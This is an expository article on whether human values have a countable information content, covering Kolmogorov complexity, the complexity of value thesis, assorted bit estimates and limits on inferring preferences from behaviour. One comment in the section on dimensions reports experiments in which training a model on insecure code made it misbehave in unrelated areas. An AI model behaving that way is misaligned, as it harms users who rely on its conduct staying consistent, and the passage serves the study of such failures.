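# Whether human values form a fixed target whose information content can be counted

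## What it means to count the bits in a set of values

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want them to. Researchers often describe the goal as giving a system "human values", and some treat those values as a quantity of information, a body of facts about what people care about that has to get into the system. They can then ask how many bits human values contain and whether training supplies enough of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought the idea to prominence in the late 2000s by arguing that human values have no short description. Later writers have tried to estimate how long the shortest description would be, usually to work out how hard alignment is.

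Anyone who counts the bits in human values assumes that "human values" refers to one definite thing with one length in bits. Whether it does depends on what people's values are like and on how such lengths behave mathematically. The mathematics is the easier part and comes first.

### Bits, descriptions and readers

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Choosing among four such options takes two bits, choosing among 1,024 takes ten, and in general choosing among N takes log2 N bits. An object's description length is the number of bits in a message from which a given reader can reconstruct the object. The reader can be a person or a machine, as long as the sender and reader use the same decoding method, fixed in advance.

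To count the bits in a person's values, we first need to put the values in mathematical form. The usual choice is a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. A ranking is cruder because it records only the order of the outcomes.

Suppose a woman wants to send a friend her ranking of 1,000 outcomes, and both have the same numbered list of them. If her ranking follows no pattern, she has to name the best outcome (1,000 possibilities, so about 9.97 bits), then the next best of the remaining 999, and so on to the bottom. The total is log2(1000!), about 8,530 bits, or roughly a kilobyte. A cleverer code will not shorten most rankings by much, because there are too few short messages to give each ranking its own. Fewer than one ranking in 500,000 has a description more than 20 bits shorter than this total.

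Now suppose her ranking follows the number of people alive in each outcome, and her friend already has a table with that figure and 200 others for every outcome. She only has to send an instruction to sort the table, the column to sort by (8 bits) and the direction (1 bit), so a few dozen bits are enough. If her friend instead has a file of 16 complete rankings that includes hers, she can send her ranking's position in the file, which takes 4 bits.

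The ranking could be the same each time, because an order based on population looks patternless to someone without the table. Only the friend's prior knowledge changed, and the description length fell from 8,530 bits to 4. Description length therefore depends on both the object and the reader, so a bit count is incomplete without a specified reader.

A full utility function takes more bits to specify than a ranking. A table that assigns each of the 1,000 outcomes one of 1,024 levels has 10,000 bits before any compression. Nobody can list all the outcomes that matter in real life, so a usable description of someone's values has to be a rule that also covers cases nobody has thought of. Such a rule is a program, and algorithmic information theory studies how long a program has to be to produce a given output.

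### Kolmogorov complexity

Two theories measure information in bits. Claude Shannon's, from 1948, gives an average over all the messages that a source with known probabilities might send. The other, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed in the 1960s, measures the information in a single object without using probabilities. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) point out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that the two measures can differ greatly, since a source that only ever sends one of two messages has an entropy (Shannon's average) of at most one bit, however complex each message is. Kolmogorov thought that Shannon's measure suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams but doubted that it could be applied to a novel. A particular set of values is more like the novel, because it is a single object.

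The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a chosen reference machine. A string of a million 1s and the first million digits of π both have low complexity, because short programs can print them. The result of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. Conditional complexity, K(x given y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. K(ranking) is about 8,530 bits, K(ranking given the table) is a few dozen bits, and K(ranking given the file) is 4 bits plus the length of a short lookup program. Apart from such small overheads, extra knowledge can only lower the figure, because a program can ignore y.

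No general procedure can calculate K. If one existed, a short program could use it to search for the first string with a complexity above a million bits and print it. That program would then describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. A working description of a string x gives an upper bound on K(x), but in general there is no way to tell how far that bound lies above the true value. Estimates of the complexity of human values share this limitation.

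### The choice of reference machine

K(x) also depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, prove it with the languages Lisp and Java. Take the shortest Java program that prints x, and put in front of it a translator, written in Lisp, that runs Java programs. The two together are a Lisp description of x, longer than the Java program by the length of the translator. That length is the same whatever x is. The argument also works in the other direction, so for every x

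|K_Lisp(x) − K_Java(x)| ≤ C,

where C depends on the two languages and not on x. The same holds for any two general-purpose languages or machines.

This is a strong result for a sequence that grows without limit, because a fixed constant becomes negligible relative to the sequence's length. It is much weaker for a single object, and Grünwald and Vitányi write that "a statement such as K(a) = b is not very meaningful." If C is 100,000 bits, two machines can disagree completely about an object of 8,530 bits, while for an object of a billion bits they disagree by at most 0.01%. Whether the constant matters therefore depends on the size of the object, which for human values is what people are trying to find out.

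For any string, however complicated, there is a universal machine on which its complexity is 1 bit. Such a machine can be made by modifying an ordinary one to print that string whenever its program starts with a 1. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, regard this as a nuisance that arises only in contrived cases. They propose allowing only "natural" machines, those that have a short translator on a reference machine that everybody accepts. They concede that no such agreed machine exists, and that choosing the most natural one as the standard would be circular.

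Their remedy deals with machines that someone has rigged for one string. It helps less with values, because the relevant readers contain a lot of information about people for ordinary reasons. A language model with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 trillion bits, which it acquired from human writing. A bare machine can imitate a machine with that model built in once it has received the parameters, so the translator and the guaranteed limit on the disagreement may both be as large as 1.6 trillion bits. Rathmanner and Hutter also observe that, for prediction, the choice of machine matters much less if one first supplies it with a large body of background knowledge, in the extreme case all of science. That would probably help with values too, but one would then have to choose the background knowledge instead of the machine.

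### The complexity of value thesis

Yudkowsky's claim is called the complexity of value thesis. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) states that "even idealized human preferences" have high Kolmogorov complexity. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia-style page that Yudkowsky edited with others, puts the thesis more fully, saying there is "no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences". A "meta" solution is an indirect one, such as a system that studies people and works out what they want. The thesis allows for indirect solutions but rules out a short, direct statement of the goal.

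Part of the case that human values take many bits to describe is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Some of these might be only means to others. For example, people might want freedom only because it makes them happy. Arbital tests this by imagining a very powerful agent that cares only about happiness. A weak agent with that goal might well promote freedom, but a powerful one would do better by filling the world with brains set to maximum happiness, which would have no freedom. If that outcome seems terrible, freedom is not just a means to happiness. Each value that passes this test adds to the description, and each needs further detail. Someone explaining "worthwhile happiness" to a machine has to exclude stimulating the brain's pleasure center with a wire, then exclude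 pleasant simulations, and then say what makes a relationship real.

Another part of the case is a counting argument. Most strings of 1,000 bytes have no short description, so we should expect a specification of value to have none either. Arbital puts the share of such strings that compress to 990 bytes at less than 1 in 1,024, but the true share is far smaller, below one in 10^23, because ten bytes are 80 bits. The argument's weakness is that this figure applies to strings chosen at random. Evolution and culture produced human values, and a process with some regularity can leave regularities in its results. The argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who offers a simple formula for value, but it does not show that every such formula fails, and Arbital concedes that there is no general demonstration of this.

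If the thesis is read as a claim about K in the strict sense, a very short program might be a counterexample. A Turing machine (a minimal model of a computer) with perhaps 100 states might pick out human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories until one produced a species like ours. Arbital excludes this program because it would need an absurd amount of computing power and would create and destroy billions of sentient beings. Leonid Levin's variant of Kolmogorov complexity, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, would hardly penalize it, since 10^50 steps add only 166 bits. So the thesis is about descriptions that developers could use in practice and would be willing to use, and its truth depends on what those are.

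Complex values also differ from complex outcomes, so one cannot infer the length of a set of values from the variety of the world it would lead to. The rule that decides who has won a game of Go is short, yet programs that pursue only a win play with great intricacy. Complex values can also lead to simple outcomes. Imagine a man who cares about a thousand unrelated things. Modest resources would fully satisfy 999 of them, but the last, say the number of happy mice, goes on mattering however many there are. On a normal income his life looks as varied as anyone's, but given a galaxy he would mostly make mice, and his future would take far less description than his values. This assumes that the thousand values add up. If they multiply, so that a zero on one makes the total zero, he cannot neglect the other 999.

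### The argument from counting

People want the number so they can compare it with the information in training data. Developers often train AI systems on human judgments about which of two answers is better, and each judgment carries at most one bit. Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* states the limit this way: each bit of evidence can eliminate at most half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses. (A surprising answer can eliminate more than half, but the average is never more than one bit.) Recovering an arbitrary ranking of 1,000 outcomes takes at least 8,530 such comparisons in the worst case. If human values take many bits to specify, the data may run out before it has settled everything. Arbital raises the worry that labeled examples might leave 50 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification ambiguous. Since 50 bytes are 400 bits, up to 2^400 different specifications would then fit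 the examples equally well. This is less of a worry if values take few bits to specify. The online essay *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* suggests that if about ten dimensions govern them, further comparisons should start to add little after about 150. At the other extreme, the LessWrong post *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* estimates 10^8 to 10^12 bytes.

Behind all such comparisons lies an argument that authors seldom write out:

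1. "Human values" picks out one object, the target that a specification has to describe.
2. That object has a description length, up to a small constant.
3. It is the object that developers use training to convey.
4. So one can compare the bits in the object with the bits that training supplies.

The first premise matters most philosophically, and the mathematics of description assumes it, because K(x) is defined only for a given x. The premise about length already looks doubtful, because the constant is small only between readers with similar knowledge. As for what training conveys, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that AI safety researchers often describe harms as models being "misaligned" with human values. The harms they list range from toxic speech to agents that take unauthorized actions, and a developer could try to prevent those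 without considering all of human values.

Even if all three premises hold, the size of a dataset is a poor measure of how much it reveals about values. A terabyte of weather records, for example, reveals next to nothing about fairness. The comparison should use mutual information, which is the amount of information one thing gives about another. The description length should also be conditional on what the system already knows. A commenter on *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* argued that the remaining length is much lower given a snapshot of the Internet, and that this is the more relevant figure for a system trained on such data.

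Counting the bits in human values therefore requires specifying five things: whose values are counted, at what time, after what idealization, for what reader, and to what tolerance. Idealization replaces what people value now with what they would value after, say, long reflection. Tolerance is how far a description may depart from the target and still count as correct. The complexity of value thesis specifies some of these. MIRI's version specifies the idealization, since it concerns what people would want in reflective equilibrium, the state someone reaches after examining and correcting their own ways of judging. Arbital's version requires "enough of the possible value", which sets a vague tolerance, and its restriction to workable methods of building AI partly specifies the reader. Neither version specifies whose values are counted or at what time. MIRI writes of what "we" should do, which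 could mean one programmer in 2013 or everyone who will ever live.

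## Estimates already made and what each of them counted

The most detailed estimate, from a LessWrong post, is 10^8 to 10^12 bytes (roughly 10^9 to 10^13 bits). It is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation meant only to find the right power of ten. The post contains several estimates, which measure different things.

### From the genome to a shelf of books

The post starts with an upper bound. Suppose a machine had unlimited computing power, the complete human genome, the genomes of enough crops to feed a farming society, some basic biochemistry and a few facts about the Earth's climate. It could simulate people, then whole societies, and study them until it worked out what they value. The post puts these inputs at about 10 gigabytes, or 8 × 10^10 bits, but says this may be ten or a hundred times too high, because much of the genome probably has no bearing on values.

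Nobody could run that simulation, so the post then makes a more practical estimate of how much developers would have to tell an AI system of roughly human ability before they could trust it with a task like curing cancer. Its high estimate is a hundred 1,000-page books on each of a hundred subjects, such as medicine, ergonomics and ecology. Those ten million pages would take up about 100 gigabytes, or a terabyte with plenty of illustrations.

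The low estimates are based on people who look after others without knowing everything about them. Zookeepers keep most species alive, and breed many of them, after some training and a moderate amount of reading, so ten long books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine, between 100 megabytes and a gigabyte, might be enough for one species. Parents need even less. A handful of parenting books, about 10 megabytes, can noticeably improve how someone raises a child, and from this the post gives a guess of about 100 megabytes for everything a parent has learned about raising children.

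The parent's 100 megabytes leave out most of what a parent uses. Parents are human and can often tell how a child feels by imagining being in the child's place. The post accounts for this by giving its AI system a language model that can simulate people's reactions. It leaves the model's size out of the count, on the grounds that developers will build such models anyway. The low end of the range is therefore a conditional complexity, the length of the instructions needed by a system that already has a language model and a copy of the internet, whereas the genome figure is for a reader who knows almost nothing about people.

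The simulation and the books also differ in their target. The simulation would yield human values to any precision, but the books only have to get the system to treat people tolerably while it keeps learning. At first, that treatment might be no better than a good zoo gives its animals. The post does not estimate the length of a finished account of human values, which its author suspects would be vast.

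A reader with a copy of the internet should not need most of the books either. The post itself suggests replacing much of the text with a bibliography. Naming one book out of 100 million takes about 27 bits, so listing all 10,000 takes at most 270,000 bits, or 33 kilobytes. The list gives the reader the same books as the 100 gigabytes of text and is about three million times shorter.

### What remains for a reader who knows about people

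The bibliography illustrates the comment that complexity is much lower relative to a snapshot of the internet, but the commenter gave no figure. The closest thing to a measurement is in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026). It defines the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the task when it can use the model's weights. The researchers built short programs and measured their lengths, which gives upper bounds on the minimum. Each program contained a compressed prompt, a compressed set of training examples, or a small set of adjustments to the model.

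After their initial training on text, the tested models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits was enough to raise the score of one of them, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3, to 72.2%. About 4,000 bits greatly improved a smaller model's translations from English to French. The best performance found on following instructions took a little over 10^7 bits.

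So the commenter was right about these tasks, at least if one accepts good but imperfect scores. None of them tests values, though, and even for a fixed task and model there is no single number. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, kept improving at mathematics until the program reached 5 × 10^10 bits, about 6 gigabytes. With versions of the models that their developers had trained further, lengthening the program beyond about 10^4 bits made little difference. The further training had included practice material for the same tests, which may explain part of this. Either way, the information was now in the model, so the program no longer had to supply it.

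Repeating the measurement for values would require a scoring function to mark the model's answers. Unlike in arithmetic, where nobody disputes the marking, whoever writes that function has to decide what the target is before measuring anything.

In a 2010 online exchange, two commenters counted different things. One proposed that a drive to have grandchildren is a good enough approximation of human values, since nobody cares much whether Jim prefers strawberry jam to raspberry. The other replied that a good approximation should come within about 10 bits of the true description, and that this one would fall perhaps 500 bits short. Neither figure came from a calculation. A description that is 10 bits short leaves 1,024 equally likely candidates, and one that is 500 bits short leaves about 3 × 10^150.

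The proposer replied that the AI system would live in the same world as people, so nobody would have to describe the environment to it. The critic answered that shared background helps only after the machine has one person's values. If it already has Anna's, a short message may be enough to convey Ben's, because the two have much in common. K(Ben's values given Anna's) can be small while K(Anna's values) is very large, and the proposer's argument supports only a small value for the first.

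### Testing the genome bound

The genome is an attractive ceiling because biologists know its size. It has about 3 billion bases, and each is one of four letters and so takes 2 bits, which makes 6 × 10^9 bits or 750 megabytes. One forum commenter, who treated people as maximizers of their own genes, used a compressed size of 70 megabytes as a first estimate of the complexity of their values. (That is less than a tenth of the raw size, which seems optimistic.)

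In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that the meaningful part of the genome could not exceed 25 megabytes. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive, selection picks one child in eight, which supplies at most 3 bits per generation, while mutation keeps eroding the information selection has built up. Computer simulations did not support the argument, according to a summary of the discussion on LessWrong. In one by Wei Dai, the information that selection could sustain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. If that held generally, the whole genome could be meaningful.

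Later theory suggests a reason. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022), Hledík, Barton and Tkačik show that, for the same cost of selection, weak selection on many sites maintains far more information than strong selection on each. For weak selection in large populations with frequent mutation, they give the same inverse-square relationship that Dai found. They still think the genome probably contains much less than its maximum of 6 × 10^9 bits. In one of their simulations, selection put only 88 bits into a genome with room for 1,000.

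However, their measure counts how far selection has moved a population from what chance would have produced, which is not quite the right measure for values. A quirk of human nature that spread by luck adds nothing to that count, but a description of what people care about would have to include it.

A more serious problem is that values do not come from the genome alone. They come from a genome developing in an environment, so what actually follows is

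K(values) ≤ K(genome) + K(environment) + c,

where "environment" covers everything that shapes people as they grow up, including their culture and its history, and c is the length of the program that simulates development. The genome bound drops the middle term. The LessWrong post says as much, since it limits the bound to values apart from history and social context. But a simulation that starts from the genome and the climate would produce some human society, probably with languages and religions that nobody on Earth has ever had. Picking out the values of people alive today would take further information, and the genome bound gives no idea how much.

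Two figures suggest how large the missing term might be. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) calculates that listing every connection in a human brain would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain, and the details have to come from elsewhere. Rats, for example, are born able to form mental maps, but what the maps contain depends on where the rats go. Some of the brain's wiring is presumably random or redundant, so 3.7 × 10^15 is far too high as an estimate of what a person has learned. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986, from how quickly people take in and lose material, that an adult's memory holds about 2 × 10^9 bits. That is a third of the genome's capacity, for one person, and it is unknown how much of it concerns values.

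In *The big picture of alignment talk part 1*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth estimates the complexity of the generators of human values, the inborn machinery that takes in experience and produces values. He accepts that the values themselves are complex but argues that the generators may be simple, because the genome is small and much of it specifies ordinary biology. One listener summed up his estimate as tens or hundreds of things about as complicated as a fuzzy face detector. On this view, if researchers identified the generators and gave an AI system the kind of experience people have, the system could reconstruct human values, up to the usual variation between people from similar environments.

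Another listener objected to setting the ordinary biology aside. Thyroid disorders change people's moods, and thereby the values they express. Someone who went through adolescence in two days or could not feel pain would probably care about different things. The size of the generators is therefore less certain than the size of the genome.

Other evidence on innate machinery is mixed. The online essay *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that genes can wire a detector for cute faces to the eye, because the nerve cells involved sit in predictable places, but can't do the same for a learned idea, such as the belief that someone has higher status than you, because each brain stores it somewhere different. This argument favors simple generators. But *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) points out that monkeys fear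 snakes soon after birth, so at least some quite specific concerns are inborn.

Even if the inborn reward system has a short description, that would not limit how long a description of a person's eventual values must be. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who draws on neuroscience, has talked of thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal program written for human readers) for the reward system. If that means 5,000 lines of 40 characters, it comes to 1.6 million bits before compression. A child may learn to talk partly because being understood is rewarding. That reward takes very little to describe, but Landauer put an adult's knowledge of words at 5 × 10^8 bits. The extra information comes from years of listening, and values may build up in much the same way.

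### Dimensions and bits

Some arguments that values are simple count dimensions, meaning the number of separate quantities that a person's choices depend on. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* proposes that evolution squeezed human motivation through a small number of channels, and that people's values are learnable only because of this. To show how much it matters, the post uses a bound from Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's work on learning from demonstrations. A learner watches an expert who is maximizing a weighted sum of k features, and the bound gives a number of demonstrations, m, that is enough for the learner to do almost as well:

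m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ).

Here ε is the acceptable shortfall, δ is the chance of failure, and γ sets how far ahead the expert looks, about 10 steps at 0.9 and about 100 steps at 0.99. The post uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With ten features, the formula gives 1.2 million demonstrations for the 10-step horizon and 120 million for the 100-step horizon. With 1,000 features, it gives 210 million and 21 billion. The post concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples, but that the number falls by a factor of about 200 if values have few dimensions.

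The formula gives a number of demonstrations that is sufficient, but a learner might need far fewer, so the formula does not support the words "at least". It also assumes that the learner can already measure all k features in any situation. If one feature is how fair an outcome is, the learner already knows how to recognize fairness and has to learn only how much the expert cares about it.

The number of dimensions in a utility function does not determine how many bits it takes to describe. A function with ten features needs ten weights, which take 160 bits at 16 bits each, but a full description also has to include a program for computing each feature, and those programs could be of any length. Even a one-dimensional description can be long, because a single number may need 8,530 binary digits to encode a patternless ranking of 1,000 outcomes.

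The post describes a test of its idea in which people make many pairwise comparisons and researchers see how well the first N predict the rest. With ten dimensions, the curve of prediction accuracy against N should have an elbow near 150 comparisons, but the post reports no results. An elbow there would show that a predictor with the right features needs to learn only a few weights. This would be evidence about how long a description of values that predictor needs, but not about how long a description of the features would be.

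The same distinction came up in the comments on the post. A language model represents text as a long list of numbers, and researchers can often find a "direction", a fixed pattern across the list whose strength tracks some property of the text. One commenter pointed to experiments in which training a model on one kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, made it behave badly in unrelated areas. A few directions often controlled this change, which seemed to imply that the model's understanding of morality takes up very little space.

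The reply was that such a direction shows how the model rates things on a scale of goodness it already has. The model probably has a direction for elephants too, but one 16-bit number could not explain elephants to an alien. The numbers in the direction have meaning only in combination with the rest of the model. The commenter who had raised the experiments agreed that the model's conception of goodness must lie in its weights. The post's author granted that each dimension can have a long description, though not an arbitrarily long one.

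That commenter then offered a different bound. Some of the models in question have 8 billion parameters, which at 8 bits each take up 8 gigabytes, or 6.4 × 10^10 bits. If such a model contains a decent approximation of goodness, the approximation takes up no more space than that. This is ten times the size of the genome, but the model already exists and an ordinary computer can read it, so this is probably the most usable of the upper bounds. It holds only if the approximation is decent, and it also counts everything else the model knows. The commenter hoped that researchers could measure what fraction of the weights deals with goodness. That fraction may not be well defined, because an idea like harm draws on what the model knows about bodies, money and promises, and someone would have to decide how much of that to include.

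The table below lists the estimates in order of size. The largest is nearly a trillion times the smallest. Even the three figures for the human genome, which describe roughly the same object, differ by a factor of 30.

| Estimate | Bits | What it counts | What the reader already has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vergara-Browne and colleagues, mathematics | 4,358 | A program that brings a model to 72.2% on school problems | The model's weights and standard software |
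| Arbital's illustration | 8,000 | An imagined exact specification of worthwhile happiness | Not stated |
| Byrnes's pseudocode, converted to bits | about 1.6 × 10^6 | The inborn reward system | A learning brain and a human environment |
| Yudkowsky, 2007 | 2 × 10^8 | The part of the genome that selection can maintain | Everything else that development needs |
| Forum comment on genes | 5.6 × 10^8 | The compressed human genome | The same |
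| Parenting or zookeeping books | 8 × 10^8 to 8 × 10^9 | Enough advice to look after people tolerably | Human-level ability, a language model and the internet |
| Landauer, 1986 | 2 × 10^9 | Everything one adult remembers | Not stated |
| Human genome, uncompressed | 6 × 10^9 | Every base, whether or not it affects values | Everything else that development needs |
| Weights of an 8-billion-parameter model | 6.4 × 10^10 | All the model's knowledge, including its idea of goodness | Software that runs the model |
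| Human and crop genomes | 8 × 10^10 | Inputs for simulating human societies | Unlimited computing power |
| Library of 10,000 books | 8 × 10^11 to 8 × 10^12 | Detailed knowledge of how to treat people | Human-level ability and the language of the books |
| Zador, brain wiring | 3.7 × 10^15 | Every connection in one brain | A numbered list of neurons |

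## Whether one person has a definite set of values

People who estimate the complexity of human values measure different things, such as genomes, books and brains, so their answers differ. They might agree better if they all described one adult at one moment, but even then it can be unclear what that person values. Suppose Maria sets her alarm for six o'clock because she wants to study before work, but when it rings, she switches it off and sleeps until eight. At six o'clock, she could be said to value either studying or sleeping more.

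### Four things that could count as her values

Maria chose to sleep, which was also what she felt like doing. But her considered judgment is that studying matters more. Her brain also has a reward signal, activity that reinforces whatever she has just done, and a warm bed may trigger it whether or not she approves.

Economists have had to decide which of these they mean by a "preference". In the 1930s John Hicks and Roy Allen tried to rid economics of the psychology of pleasure, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they still treated preferences as mental evaluations rather than summaries of behavior made after the fact. Maria may have chosen against her preferences if they are mental evaluations, but not if they only summarize her choices.

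Each candidate has its own description length. A full account of Maria's choices is a policy, a rule that gives her action in every situation she could meet. It would include how she ties her shoes and which words she stumbles over, so it would be very long and mostly irrelevant. Her felt desires at six o'clock might fit on a page, but most of them would be gone by noon. Her considered judgments also sound short, but only to a reader who can fill in the details. If she says she likes poetry, she could mean that she writes poems every day or that she reads one a month. The rule behind the reward signal might take 1.6 million bits, if Byrnes's pseudocode is about the right length. But that rule would be nearly the same for everyone, so it would reveal little about Maria in particular.

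### Splitting behavior into a planner and a reward

A single set of values may lie behind all four, but an observer could not infer it from her behavior without further assumptions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) showed that this limit applies to every method of inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer people's goals from their behavior.

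They represent a person by two parts. The reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner, p, is whatever turns a reward function into behavior, so it contains all the person's intelligence, habits and biases. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, π:

p(R) = π.

The observer wants to find R but sees only π. To make the task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the whole policy, including what Maria would do in situations she will never meet, so watching her for longer cannot help.

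Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-step proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy. So Maria's behavior is compatible with her wanting to study, to sleep or to destroy the Moon, given a suitable planner.

Researchers already knew that many different reward functions can explain the same choices, even for a rational person. Some of the differences don't matter, since doubling every reward leaves the same actions best. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how economists narrow down the possibilities by fixing some reward in advance. In a study of people who read serialized fiction, for example, the researchers set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. Observing a rational person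 in enough different environments can also help, but no number of environments is enough when the observer does not know how rational the person is.

The mistake could be serious. Regret is the gap between what a course of action achieves and the best possible result. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an AI system does on Maria's behalf, there is a reward function that her behavior does not rule out and for which the system's regret is at least half the largest possible.

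### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Scientists face a similar problem, since infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and they usually deal with it by preferring simple theories. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that an observer cannot solve the problem the same way, by choosing the planner and reward function that together have the lowest Kolmogorov complexity. The table shows five planner-reward pairs that all produce the same behavior.

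| Planner and reward function | What it implies about Maria | Length of the reward function |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonable pair | She wants to study but gives in to comfort | Unknown |
| A planner that ignores rewards, with every reward zero | She wants nothing and acts by reflex | Almost nothing |
| A planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever she does | She wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds | About as long as her policy |
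| The same with both signs reversed | She always does the thing she most dislikes | About as long as her policy |
| The reasonable pair with both signs reversed | She wants to avoid studying but acts like someone who wants to study and gives in to comfort | About the same as in the reasonable pair |

The three pairs in the middle are degenerate, meaning that they fit the behavior without explaining it. They are nevertheless close to the shortest pairs possible. Since applying p to R produces the policy, no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy itself:

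K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

A short program can also build each degenerate pair from the policy:

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c′.

A degenerate pair is therefore at most c + c′ bits longer than the shortest compatible pair, and both constants are small in any ordinary programming language.

The last row of the table is more worrying, because reversing the reward function and having the planner reverse it back leaves behavior unchanged and adds only a few bits. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so even a 20-bit difference would favor the shorter version by about a million to one. But description lengths can easily differ by more than 20 bits between two reference machines, so the choice of machine could determine whether we conclude that Maria loves or hates the things she seems to love. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that penalizing long running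 times does not solve the problem.

They argue, but do not prove, that the reasonable pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, because separating what Maria wants from her mistakes in every situation takes a lot of detail. For instance, people will pay more or less for goods after seeing an irrelevant number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair must specify how much of each price is due to this bias, whereas a degenerate pair contains almost no information about bias.

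One critic objected that the reasonable pair could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate Maria's behavior. The critic added that a similar argument would count against physics, because one could always replace the laws of nature with a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Armstrong answered that the reasonable pair yields two things, her policy and a measure of her bias in each situation. Its length is therefore at least about

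K(π) + K(bias given π).

The disagreement is about the second term. If a short program could work out Maria's biases from her behavior, the critic could be right. Nobody has found such a program, which is some evidence that none exists, although nobody has searched systematically. Even if the critic is right, the reversed pair is only a few bits longer than the reasonable one.

So the shortest description of a person's behavior does not determine her values or how long a description of them would be. In the table, describing Maria's reward function takes anywhere from almost no bits to as many as describing her entire policy.

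She may still have values, since the theorem concerns what an observer can learn from behavior, and there may be other evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She calls with a hand that only four tens can beat. She may want Bob's money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win and have guessed from his confidence that he has the four tens. These opposite goals lead to the same action. Someone who could look inside Alice's head might find that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, which would suggest that she wanted the money. But they would first have to know which brain activity represents the cards, and behavior alone does not settle that either.

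### What an assumption adds

People judge each other's goals every day, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as behaving rationally.

The most common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that people choose well apart from random errors, as *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes. In a standard version, the odds of choosing one action over another are e^d, where d is how much better the first action is for the person, in suitable units. Suppose Maria stays in bed on nine mornings out of ten. The odds are 9 to 1, so d = ln 9, or about 2.2 in favor of sleep. But she also sets the alarm on nine evenings out of ten, which gives 2.2 in favor of getting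 up.

An observer who trusts her evening choices will conclude that she values getting up but has a morning bias of 4.4 units that outweighs this. An observer who trusts her morning choices will conclude that she values sleep and is too optimistic in the evenings, also by 4.4 units. Both accounts fit the data perfectly, so the conclusion depends on which choices the observer assumes are trustworthy. Observing more mornings and evenings would only make the 4.4 estimate more precise.

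Such assumptions can work well in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred drivers' tastes from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Its reward function had 360 million parameters. At 16 bits each that is 5.8 × 10^9 bits, almost as much as the uncompressed human genome, just for preferences about routes. (Many of the parameters presumably describe roads and not drivers.)

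Researchers can also replace some assumptions with measurements. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that modeling people's systematic mistakes can give better estimates of what they want than assuming they make none. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes recording behavior on tasks where the reward is known, so that a system can learn how a person's actions relate to her goals. If Maria earns a dollar for each puzzle she solves, her errors reveal something about her planner. Applying the result to her mornings still requires assuming that she makes the same kinds of mistakes then.

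How many bits do the assumptions take? Armstrong has said that two bits are enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs. The trouble is that slightly less degenerate pairs then take their place, and by the time an observer has excluded all of those as well, they have more or less written out the right answer by hand. If A is a set of assumptions that is sufficient to derive the reward function from the policy, then

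K(R given π) ≤ K(A) + c.

Whether A belongs in the count depends on what the reader already knows. Armstrong thinks that people find it easy to separate goals from mistakes because they have an ordinary human understanding of other minds, but that this understanding is very hard to write down. A language model may have acquired much of it from human writing, in which case developers need not supply that part again, but a machine that starts with no such understanding would need all of it. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his plan, in which people build in the right assumptions and leave most of the inference to the AI system.

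I would not be enough, though, to add K(A) to the total, because these bits may not be about Maria.

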